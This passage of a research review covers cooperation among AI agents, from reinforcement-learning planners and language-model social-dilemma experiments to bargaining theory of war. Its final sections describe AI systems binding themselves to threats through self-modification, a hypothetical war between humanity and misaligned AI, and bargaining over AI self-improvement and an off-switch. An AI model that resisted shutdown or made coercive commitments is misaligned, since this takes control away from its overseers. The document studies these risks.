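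These totals hid a large loss for some agents. When the goal was total reward, the worst-off agent lost about 200 points per episode, because the same agents always did the cleaning. When the goal was the worst-off agent's reward, Gemini's programs raised that reward to 290, while the total fell by only 1%. Sonnet's total fell from 3.12 to 2.57. All four runs with this goal produced a fairness rule, usually a cleaning rota, but none of the four runs that maximised the total did.

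Gallego points out that this is coordination, not cooperation between self-interested agents. One program controls all ten agents, so none can refuse its turn at cleaning. The result is most useful as a warning about choosing what to maximise.

### Is the problem in Coins solved?

Baumann's planner had two difficulties in Coins. Training was slow and unreliable, and one player could end up far worse off. Methods that pay or redistribute can be compared by what they would demand of a planner in such a game:

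| Method | What it has to know | Where the incentives come from | Number of players | What remains once players cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Players' parameters and expected rewards | The planner | 2 to 10 | Fines, unless cooperation is already an equilibrium |
| Yang and colleagues | Others' actions, rewards and way of learning | The other players | 2 to 5 | Payments continue |
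| Altmann and colleagues | Honest reports from neighbours | Transfers between players | 2 to 12 | No transfers between equal cooperators |
| Balaguer and colleagues | The results of many full learning runs | The common fund | 4 | The designer still divides the fund |
| Oin and colleagues | Everyone's resources, contributions and links | The common pools | 50 | The planner still divides the pools |
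| *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* | The game and the players' moves or strategies | The mediator | Any fixed number | Average payment approaches zero |

The best evidence on reliability comes from DRIVE, which produced high cooperation in Coins over 20 runs of 40,000 episodes. Baumann's planner needed more than 100,000 episodes and never reached full cooperation in five runs, though the comparison is rough because the implementations differ. But DRIVE is a fixed, hand-written rule, and the learned payments of Yang and colleagues did worse in two-player Coins. Most of the progress in this game therefore came from writing the incentive by hand instead of learning it. Because DRIVE's rule is based on differences in reward, it also doesn't need to work out whose coin a player has taken, a task that probably confused Baumann's planner.

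There is less evidence on the unequal results. Gallego's experiments suggest that a planner should give weight to the worst-off player, and Oin and colleagues show that high cooperation and moderate inequality can occur together. Neither study used Coins.

Only Baumann and colleagues tested what happens when the incentives are switched off. Yang, Altmann, Oin and their colleagues kept the incentives in place throughout their main experiments. In Coins, a player still gains 1 point by taking a coin of the other's colour after a planner is removed. Unless the players have also learned to retaliate, their cooperation would probably decay as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

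## Which rules get language-model agents to cooperate?

A language model can read a rule and act on it in its first game, whereas agents that learn by trial and error respond to a new incentive only gradually. Researchers can therefore test several rules on the same language model without retraining it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four rules this way: repeating the game, giving players a reputation, letting them delegate to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts. Three of the four produced a good deal of cooperation among models that otherwise defected almost every time.

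### Behaviour without any rule

In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. When the models played the game once, with no added rule, nearly all of them defected nearly every time, and they did the same in three other social dilemmas. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was the exception and cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

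The models had been told to maximise their own total points, which makes defection the correct choice in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The result therefore shows that they could identify that choice and act on it, but not what they would do without a selfish goal. The test is still realistic, because a company that sends an agent to trade or negotiate may well give it such a goal.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave the models no goal. Their Prisoner's Dilemma multiplies the same payoffs by 100, so each player can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who then receives 200. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 one-shot games.

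| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 | 96 |

Reasoning was associated with less cooperation in all four model families, but the size of the difference varied widely. DeepSeek's model almost never cooperated even without reasoning, while Claude nearly always cooperated even with it.

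Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason step by step before deciding whether to contribute to a shared pot. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% with a single step to 33% with fifteen. In one trial, the model's own list of steps ended with ensuring self-interest, although the instructions hadn't mentioned it. This complicates the comparison with Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 study, where GPT-4o cooperated only about half the time. The instruction to maximise points may explain part of that lower rate, but the researchers also asked GPT-4o to think step by step, which lowers cooperation by itself.

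Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap in a longer game, again without giving the agents a goal. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and could contribute them to a common pool, which grew by 60% before they shared it equally. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 tokens on average and the reasoning model o1-mini only 5.4. However, another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. DeepSeek-V3, which defected in 97 of Li and Shirado's 100 Prisoner's Dilemmas, contributed 14.3. A model's cooperation in one game is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

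Some earlier models were more forgiving than their instructions called for. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) told three models to collect as many points as possible over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The opponents cooperated at random with a fixed probability and never retaliated, so constant defection would have earned the most. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 still forgave opponents that defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. Newer models may defect more partly because they are better at pursuing the goal they are given.

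Some current language models cooperate often rather than defecting almost every time. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, October 2026) reported that open-source models generally cooperated more than people did in experiments of the same design. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models did so more than 80% of the time.

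### How each rule makes cooperation pay

Repetition works through the threat of losing future cooperation. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that both players use permanent punishment: they cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. A player's expected total is

2 / (1 − δ) if it always cooperates, and

3 + δ / (1 − δ) if it defects at once.

The two totals are equal at δ = 0.5, and cooperation gives the higher total when δ is larger. The experiments used δ = 0.8, which makes the totals 10 with cooperation and 7 without it.

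With reputation, players meet a new partner each round but can see some of the partner's history. In the simpler version, they see only the partner's own recent games, which can mislead them because a player that defected to punish a cheat looks much like a cheat. The fuller version adds higher-order history, which shows what the partner's past opponents had done in earlier games, and what their opponents had done. Players can then follow a norm of good standing. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it by defecting against someone who has it. Players cooperate only with those in good standing. A player that loses its standing gets 1 point a round from then on instead of 2, so the threshold for δ is again 0.5.

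A mediator makes moves on behalf of the players who delegate to it, following a plan they know in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. A player's own payoffs are then:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects | Other player delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

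Delegating to the mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates, so it weakly dominates defecting. The mediator doesn't have to pay or punish anyone.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays the other player 1.5 points. A lone defector then keeps 1.5 of its 3 points, and the cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, both against a cooperator (2 points rather than 1.5) and against a defector (1.5 rather than 1). Any payment above 1 has this effect. The models could write only whole numbers into their contracts, so they needed a payment of at least 2.

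Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four rules can support cooperation. If every player prefers a particular outcome of a one-shot game to one of the game's Nash equilibria, then each rule has an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if the game is likely enough to continue. The equilibrium is also subgame-perfect, meaning that players would still want to follow their strategies after someone had deviated, so their threats are credible. For reputation, subgame perfection requires the full higher-order history.

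Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four rules, because nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who will always defect. If the other player won't delegate, delegating earns 1 point, the same as defecting. If the other player won't sign a contract, signing has no effect. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible under each rule, but not that players will reach it. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that repeated games usually have a vast number of equilibria, and players still have to settle on one.

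### What the models did with the rules

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, which the study counts as six models. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, they played three games:

- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally.
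- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets 2 more than that number, and the other gets 2 less than it. Both would do well by naming 5, but each gains by going just below the other, which leads them down to 2.
- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest with the other, who decides at the same moment whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect.

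The models saw neutral labels for the moves and no names for the games. Under most of the rules, every combination of models played every game three times, and the study involved more than 50,000 decisions. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
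|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, higher-order history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simpler history | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts have the highest average mainly because of the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they did no better than mediation, and in the Trust Game repetition did best. There are only four games, so the order of the top three could easily change. The gap between those three and no rule is much larger and appears in every game.

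Tewolde and colleagues then calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. They started with equal shares of each model and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those with higher payoffs. The average score rose to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under mediation and under contracts. Without a rule it fell to 0.02, because more cooperative models such as GPT-4o lost share to defectors. They couldn't do this calculation for reputation.

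This is encouraging, because competition between selfish agents usually makes a social dilemma worse. But the calculation reuses payoffs from games that six fixed models had already played, so the models can't adapt their strategies, and no new model built to exploit them can enter. The result shows that the rules reward the more cooperative of these six models, but not that cooperation would survive any competitor.

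All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the games have at most four moves per player. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents and games with long sequences of choices to future work. They mention two early studies, from 2023 and 2024, that tried contracts between language models, including in long games. Contracts are harder to write for these games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract only has to set a payment for each of two moves, but in a game like Cleanup, the players would have to agree on how much cleaning counts as doing one's share and how to measure it.

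### Why reputation did so badly

According to the theorem, a continuation probability of 0.8 was high enough for reputation to support cooperation, but the models often failed to start cooperating. In the first round, when nobody had a record, all the models except Gemini defected at least half the time in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. After seeing a partner defect, they defected against it 80–100% of the time. They even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history.

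Raising the continuation probability also had the wrong effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler history, the score fell from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.41 at 0.8 and 0.32 at 0.9. Cooperation should have become easier, because a good reputation is worth more when the game is likely to go on for longer. It is therefore very unlikely that the models were making the calculation that the theorem relies on.

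A record of higher-order history lists a partner's past games, then the earlier games of each opponent in them, and so on. This extra history seems to have confused the language-model agents more than it helped. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that language models handle long histories badly, and note that people also tend to judge one another by simpler rules.

Reputation worked very well in Stag Hunt, which the study used as a baseline game with a best payoff of 5. The models averaged 3.67 without a rule and 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation. Distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation in Stag Hunt, and seeing a partner's record may be enough to overcome it. Contracts raised the average only to 4.33, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still often failed to cooperate under them, perhaps because contracts complicated a simple game.

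Reputation may be an unreliable way to sustain cooperation, even among fully rational players. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model from 2015 in which news of a defection spreads through a social network, so a defector may lose the cooperation of players it has never harmed. As conditions gradually change in this model, the largest group that can sustain cooperation may shrink suddenly from everyone to no one.

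### Who writes the mediator's plan or the contract?

The theorem assumes a suitable mediator or contract, but the models had to design these themselves. Each player proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Players could then delegate to the winning mediator or act for themselves. A winning contract took effect only if every player signed it.

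In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate, though the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant, as did 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Trust Game was harder to write contracts for, probably because its two players have different roles. Claude's contracts succeeded there 83% of the time, compared with 50–67% for the other models.

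The vote made up for much of the bad design, since the players needed only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time, and players then signed the winning contract even more often. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B delegated to the winning mediator less consistently. That explains why mediation scored lower than contracts at first but matched them once the weaker models had lost most of their share.

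Contracts also led to unequal results because they can move points between players. On the scale where 1 is the payoff for full cooperation, the Gemini version without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, while Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected, although this figure is very uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, a weakness that mattered less once there were fewer defectors.

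Contracts had already worked for agents trained from scratch. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let reinforcement learners agree on contracts in several social dilemmas, and developed a training method that led to high welfare. They also proved that in any Markov game whose state all players can see, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal if the available contracts are varied enough. Other researchers trained agents with mediators in 2021 and 2023, but Tewolde and colleagues say they were the first to test mediation with language models.

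The theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues is stronger because it rules out the bad equilibria that remain in the 2026 study. Changing the order of moves can rule them out. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes a single offer, which the other accepts or refuses. Without a deal, both defect and get 1. The second player should therefore accept any offer that gives it more than 1. The first player does best by proposing mutual cooperation, worth 4 points in total, and claiming almost 3 of them. This guarantees an efficient but very unequal outcome. Tewolde and colleagues mention such inequality as a weakness of some contracts of this kind.

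### Why one-sided promises fail

Although each player can gain from a contract, binding promises that the players make separately aren't always enough to produce an efficient outcome. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed this in 2005 with a model in which players announce at the same time what they will pay each other for every possible outcome, and then play the game. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) summarises their result: in some games, every equilibrium with such payments is inefficient, even though the game has efficient outcomes. According to Tewolde and colleagues, one-sided promises can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

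For example, suppose each player promises that if it defects, it will give the other 1.5 points. Both then cooperate and get 2, as in the contract above. But if player 1 withdraws its promise while player 2's still holds, player 2 will keep cooperating, because it would lose 1.5 points by defecting. Player 1 can then defect and get 3. Player 2 could gain the same way by withdrawing its own promise, so the two promises are not an equilibrium.

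Promising to reward the other player has a similar problem. If each offers 1.5 points for the other's cooperation, player 1 can lower its offer to just over 1. Player 2 will still cooperate, and player 1 gets almost 2.5 points instead of 2. Both players have a reason to keep lowering their offers until the offers reach 1 point, where cooperating no longer earns more points than defecting.

Promises also stop mutual defection from being an equilibrium. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) describes Jackson and Wilkie's test for whether an equilibrium of the original game survives. The equilibrium must give each player more than that player's "solo payoff", roughly what the player could secure if it alone could make promises. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player with that sole power could pay the other slightly more than 1 point to cooperate, defect itself,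 and keep almost 2. Mutual defection pays only 1, so it fails the test. The payers trained by Yang and colleagues learned the same arrangement when they played against an ordinary learner.

A contract that needs every signature removes the temptation to withdraw, because a player that refuses to sign also releases the other from its promise. It can then expect 1 point from mutual defection instead of 3 from exploiting a cooperator. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) describes how Ellingsen and Paltseva later extended Jackson and Wilkie's model by having players propose contracts for the others to sign or reject.

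One-sided promises can still work if only one player's choice affects the other. *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (2015) gives the example of a polluter and its victim. A victim that knows what the pollution is worth to the polluter can offer just enough to stop it. Without that knowledge, the victim can't in general rely on such an offer. The models in the 2026 study always saw the full payoffs, which rival companies or governments usually don't see. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) proposes a way for players to learn suitable payments without knowing each other's payoffs.

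### Who would enforce the rules?

In the experiments, software automatically followed the mediator's plan exactly and transferred every payment a contract required. Outside the experiments, contracts and mediators need someone to establish what each party did, collect from those who owe, and keep to the announced plan. A planner that collects fines has the same practical problems.

Companies in one country can rely on courts to enforce contracts, and the operator of an online market could hold a deposit from each agent and deduct any penalties. Two rival governments have no authority above them to enforce a contract. The models' written reasoning suggests that enforcement matters a great deal. When Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify this reasoning, the most common considerations were a player's own payoff and what rational opponents would do. Models that cooperate for these reasons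 would probably defect again if they expected a contract not to be enforced.

Agents could also police each other through rewards and punishments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose in each round between a group with these sanctions and one without. Members of the first group each received 20 extra tokens, which they could spend on sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave another member 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3. Agents based on GPT-4o chose this group 97.5% of the time, while agents based on o1-mini chose it only 28% of the time. The GPT-4o agents rewarded others but almost never punished them, whereas people in a similar experiment punished more than they rewarded.

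Enforcing a norm is itself a social dilemma, because the enforcer bears the burden of the sanction while the whole group benefits. In one of Li and Shirado's games, a model could give up 6 of its 100 points to take 30 from a player who had robbed someone else. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 did so in 59. The DeepSeek and Claude models, however, punished this player more often when they reasoned.

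Repetition's score of 0.99 after selection is especially interesting because repetition needs no outside enforcer. But some of the most dangerous conflicts don't repeat. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear war, which "is fought only once."

They discuss other approaches that could work in a single encounter. One is gradual disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options and each checks the other's last step before taking its own. Another is to let programs read each other's code before they act. The simplest such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both sides submit it, neither side gains by submitting anything else, but even a harmless difference between the two programs' code makes both defect.

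A more robust program cooperates outright with a probability of 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a 1% chance of being the last, so the process ends after 100 levels on average, and both cooperate. Against this program, one that always defects averages about 1.02 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, while one that always cooperates gets 2. No court or mediator has to collect anything, but each side must be able to check that the code it has read is the code the other will run.

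## Why might highly capable AI systems still fail to reach a deal?

In his thesis, Baumann regards good bargaining as a skill of its own, which doesn't follow automatically from competence at other things, and he points to the wars that humans have failed to avoid. He therefore rejects the argument that intelligent agents should be able to settle their conflicts. According to that argument, conflict destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so for any fight some settlement would have left both better off, and intelligent agents should see this. The ability to cooperate also helps with almost any goal, so learning agents might pick it up in training without anyone designing it.

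Human history is only weak evidence, though. People misjudge their chances, leaders start wars whose harms fall on others, and most disputes end without violence. An optimist can attribute wars to errors that better reasoning would remove. A fairer test is to ask which known causes of failed bargaining would remain between agents that make no mistakes.

### The bargaining model of war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states with rational leaders would ever fight. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole prize but loses 20 in the fight either way. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each side on average, so both prefer any split that gives each between 30 and 70.

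More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the losses A and B would suffer from fighting even if they won, as fractions of the prize. A will accept any share above p − a, and B will let A have any share below p + b. These limits are a + b apart, so whenever fighting causes such losses, there are deals both sides would accept. This holds however uneven the odds are, although a stronger side gets better terms.

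This result assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that neither likes gambling for its own sake. It partly supports the optimist, because it shows that a good chance of winning isn't enough to explain a war. Something must also stop the sides from finding the deal or keeping to it. Fearon finds two explanations convincing: the sides have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they can't make their promises binding.

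### Private information

If A and B each believe they have an 80% chance of winning, and fighting would cost each of them 20, each expects 60 from fighting, so no split of 100 will satisfy both. A little optimism doesn't prevent a deal, because at these costs the two estimates must add up to more than 140% to rule one out. If each side believes it has a 65% chance, each demands 45, which still leaves room for agreement.

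Greater intelligence should remove some of these disagreements, such as those that arise when leaders believe their own patriotic rhetoric, or when military analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. Fully rational sides with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. But each side knows things about its own weapons, plans and willingness to fight that the other doesn't, so even fully rational sides may disagree.

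A simple bargain shows how this can lead to war without any error of reasoning. Suppose A makes B a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. The odds are even and A's own cost of fighting is 20, but A doesn't know B's. With 60% probability, fighting would cost B 40, in which case B will settle for just over 10. With 40% probability, it would cost B only 10, in which case B will insist on 40. A can safely demand almost 60. If A demands almost 90, it gets that 60% of the time and a war worth 30 to it the rest of the time, for an average of 66. A therefore does better to accept a 40% risk of war. Fearon proves more generally that, under broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war if A's own costs aren't too large.

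A can't find out how much B would lose by fighting just by asking. If A believed the answer, a B that would lose a lot would claim that it would lose little, because this would get it 40 instead of 10. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and paid little attention. A signal is credible only if a less determined state would hesitate to send it. Mobilising troops is one example, but such signals can themselves make war more likely.

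A side may also want to hide its strength. Before their war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated that Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said so. A side that proves its advantage may also lose it. To prove that it could break into a rival's network, an AI system might reveal how, and the rival could then fix the vulnerability.

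Private information therefore remains a problem for intelligent agents, who may be better at both bluffing and detecting bluffs. They would need a way to prove a claim without giving up the advantage behind it. We can't tell from this how often they would fight. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, the same demand leads to peace with one kind of opponent and war with the other, and A can't know in advance which it faces.

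### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even sides that know everything about each other may fight if one of them expects to become weaker. Goldstein explains this in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* with two rounds of bargaining, in which the winner of an early war also collects the prize from the later round. Suppose each round's prize is 100 and a war reduces each side's payoff by 20. The declining side has an 80% chance of winning a war today but only a 20% chance tomorrow.

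A war today is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 to the declining side. If it waits, it can get at most 100 today and nothing tomorrow, because a war tomorrow would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 to it and the rising side would have no reason to give it anything. The declining side therefore attacks today.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the declining side 150 of the 200 points and the rising side 50, because a war leaves the rising side with an average of only 20. But the rising side would have to hand over 50 points tomorrow, when nobody could force it to. Fearon concludes that such preventive wars result from this inability to commit, not from the shift in power alone.

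Better reasoning doesn't help here, and foresight may even hurt, because a declining side that didn't see the shift coming wouldn't attack. However, the size of the shift matters. If the declining side's chances fell only to 70%, it could still secure 50 points tomorrow by threatening war, and waiting would be worth up to 150. Sudden jumps in power are more dangerous than gradual shifts. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon which argues that rational sides may be able to bargain their way through gradual ones.

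Some bargains themselves shift power between the parties. Whoever holds the Golan Heights has a military advantage in any later dispute, which makes the territory hard to bargain over. Goldstein expects the same difficulty if humans and AI systems negotiate over whether the systems may improve themselves, or over an off-switch. Each concession would leave the side that made it weaker in the next negotiation.

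Fearon also considers whether a deal can fail because the sides can't divide what is at stake, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing. The sides can usually add a payment, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did to allocate construction contracts. Clifton describes a version of this in which two countries that want the same territory let a simulated war decide who gets it, provided they trust the same simulator. With the numbers used earlier, each country would expect 50 from the simulation and only 30 from a real war.

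However, the loser of the simulation gets nothing, while a real war would still be worth 30 to it, so it has a reason to break the agreement and fight. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, not a separate explanation for war.

### Different ideas of fairness

A wide bargaining range creates its own difficulty, because the sides still have to choose one deal from it. Suppose two players can reach any payoffs on or below the lines joining (0, 10), (6, 8) and (10, 0), where the first number is player 1's payoff. Without a deal, both get 0, an outcome called the disagreement point.

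The Nash bargaining solution picks the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. Between (0, 10) and (6, 8), player 2 loses a third of a point for each point player 1 gains, and beyond (6, 8) player 2 loses two points for each. The product rises to 48 at (6, 8) and then falls, so (6, 8) is the Nash solution.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the players gains in proportion to the most that each could get. Here each could get at most 10, so they gain equally, and the best equal deal is about (6.7, 6.7). Player 1 prefers this rule and player 2 prefers Nash's.

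Both rules are defensible. They treat the players symmetrically, choose a deal that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other, and give the same answer whatever units the players use to measure their payoffs. They differ in how much the deals not chosen should affect the result. Suppose that all deals worth more than 6 to player 1 became impossible. The Nash solution would stay at (6, 8), because that deal would still be available and would still have the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would move to about (5, 8.3), because player 1's highest possible payoff would have fallen.

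One argument for expecting capable agents to converge on Nash's rule is that when two players take turns making offers, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. But this result depends on the bargaining procedure, and a player who dislikes the outcome has a reason to object to the procedure. An agent can calculate both solutions perfectly and still not know which one it should accept.

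Suppose each player demands what it would get under one of the two rules, and both get nothing if their demands are incompatible:

| | Player 2 demands 8 | Player 2 demands 6.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 demands 6.7 | 0, 0 | 6.7, 6.7 |
| Player 1 demands 6 | 6, 8 | 6, 6.7 |

This game resembles Chicken. Player 1 risks 6 points to gain two-thirds of a point, so insisting on 6.7 is worthwhile only if player 2 gives way more than 90% of the time. For player 2 to benefit from insisting, player 1 must give way more than about 83% of the time. Self-interested agents would therefore seldom insist unless they had committed to it in advance or had been trained to treat the rule as a principle.

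Agents that are willing to cooperate can still fail to reach a deal if they follow different norms about what counts as a cooperative outcome. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) studies this problem, which it calls normative disagreement, in trained agents. Learning methods that had produced cooperation in games with one obvious cooperative outcome often failed when several such outcomes favoured different players. Agents that could switch between norms cooperated significantly more. Accepting more norms makes an agent more likely to reach a deal, but also easier to exploit.

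Those agents were small reinforcement learners, and the experiment is now five years old. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested in 2026 usually approved a common contract, even though it left some of them much worse off than others. This suggests that disagreement over the division doesn't have to prevent a deal. However, most of their games were symmetric and had one obvious cooperative outcome, so they hardly tested what happens when two defensible rules conflict.

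### Commitments made in haste

An agent that would never gamble on a demand of 6.7 may still commit to one, because if player 1 visibly commits before player 2 has decided, player 2 has to choose between 6.7 and nothing. Player 2 could gain in the same way by committing to a demand of 8. Each therefore wants to commit first, and if both do so before learning of the other's commitment, they both get nothing.

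Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that racing to commit first could lead AI systems into disaster. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, so they make threats that are likely to work and give in to threats that are credible. An agent can win the race even without committing earlier, if the other agent learns of its commitment before making one. In his example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their earlier decisions lock them into war.

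Kokotajlo argues that even highly capable AI systems may commit themselves before they see the danger, because they gain by committing before they have thought the matter through. They may be much less wise at that point than they later become. He also argues that brutal threats and costly fights, though fairly rare among people, may be less rare among AI systems. An AI system might bind itself for life by changing its own code, which people can't easily do, and concern for reputation may restrain it less. He holds these claims weakly and does not say that disaster is the default outcome.

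An agent could protect itself by ignoring commitments that others made in order to influence it, since they would then gain nothing by committing early. An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, similarly proposed that superintelligent systems could avoid simulating the other side until they had made their own commitments. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

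In the game above, refusing to look at the other side prevents player 2 from exploiting player 1, but it doesn't make their demands compatible. A waiting period might help more, if each side could revoke its commitment after seeing the other's. Even then, the sides might race to confirm first.

### When a side wants the other to suffer

All the deals so far are possible because both sides lose by fighting. Malevolent preferences, which Baumann lists among the causes of conflict, can remove this loss for the side that has them. In the bargaining model, the range of possible deals is as wide as the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting. Suppose A and B would each lose 20 by fighting, but A values the harm to B at 45. A then has a net gain of 25, so the summed losses are −5 and no deal is possible.

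If A valued the harm at only 30, its net cost would be −10 and a deal would still be possible, because at even odds A would demand at least 60 and B would concede up to 70. B would be making concessions so that A doesn't hurt it, so A might gain from seeming more hostile than it is. Greater intelligence helps A calculate how much it can gain from its hostility but gives it no reason to become less hostile.

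### What AI changes

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni apply these questions to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that broadly matches or exceeds human abilities. AGIs might fail to avoid conflict because they don't regard it as bad for them, for example if they have hostile preferences. They might also become capable of waging a destructive war before they are capable of avoiding one. Or they might have the abilities they need to avoid conflict but not use them, for instance because they made rigid commitments earlier.

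The timing matters because the optimist's argument describes an ideal reasoner, while the first powerful systems may be far from ideal. People may also make decisions for them. Clifton notes that an AI system's human overseers may want to commit early to improve their bargaining position.

Software has advantages over governments in reaching deals. Two AI systems might let a program they both trust inspect their private information and report only whether a deal exists, so neither would have to reveal its secrets to the other. If a rising side could provably commit to giving the other side 50 points later, it would remove the reason for a preventive war. Two copies of the same system would probably interpret evidence alike and have the same idea of fairness, though they might still have different private information and work for owners with conflicting interests.

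The ability to commit also makes threats more credible. Clifton points out that the law typically doesn't let people arrange to go to prison if they fail to carry out a threat, and asks what would happen if agents could commit to anything. Transparency can help prevent some dangerous commitments, but it makes others more useful. A country that monitors its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before the rival finishes it. But a driver in the game of Chicken gains from throwing out the steering wheel only if the other driver can see it.

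Reading an AI system's code may not be enough to predict what it will do, because its behaviour can depend on billions of learned numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Even access to all of those numbers doesn't by itself show whether the system will keep a promise.

Goldstein considers a war between humanity and AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Much stronger systems would have little need to bargain. He argues that private information and shifts in power are especially likely to obstruct a deal in such a conflict.

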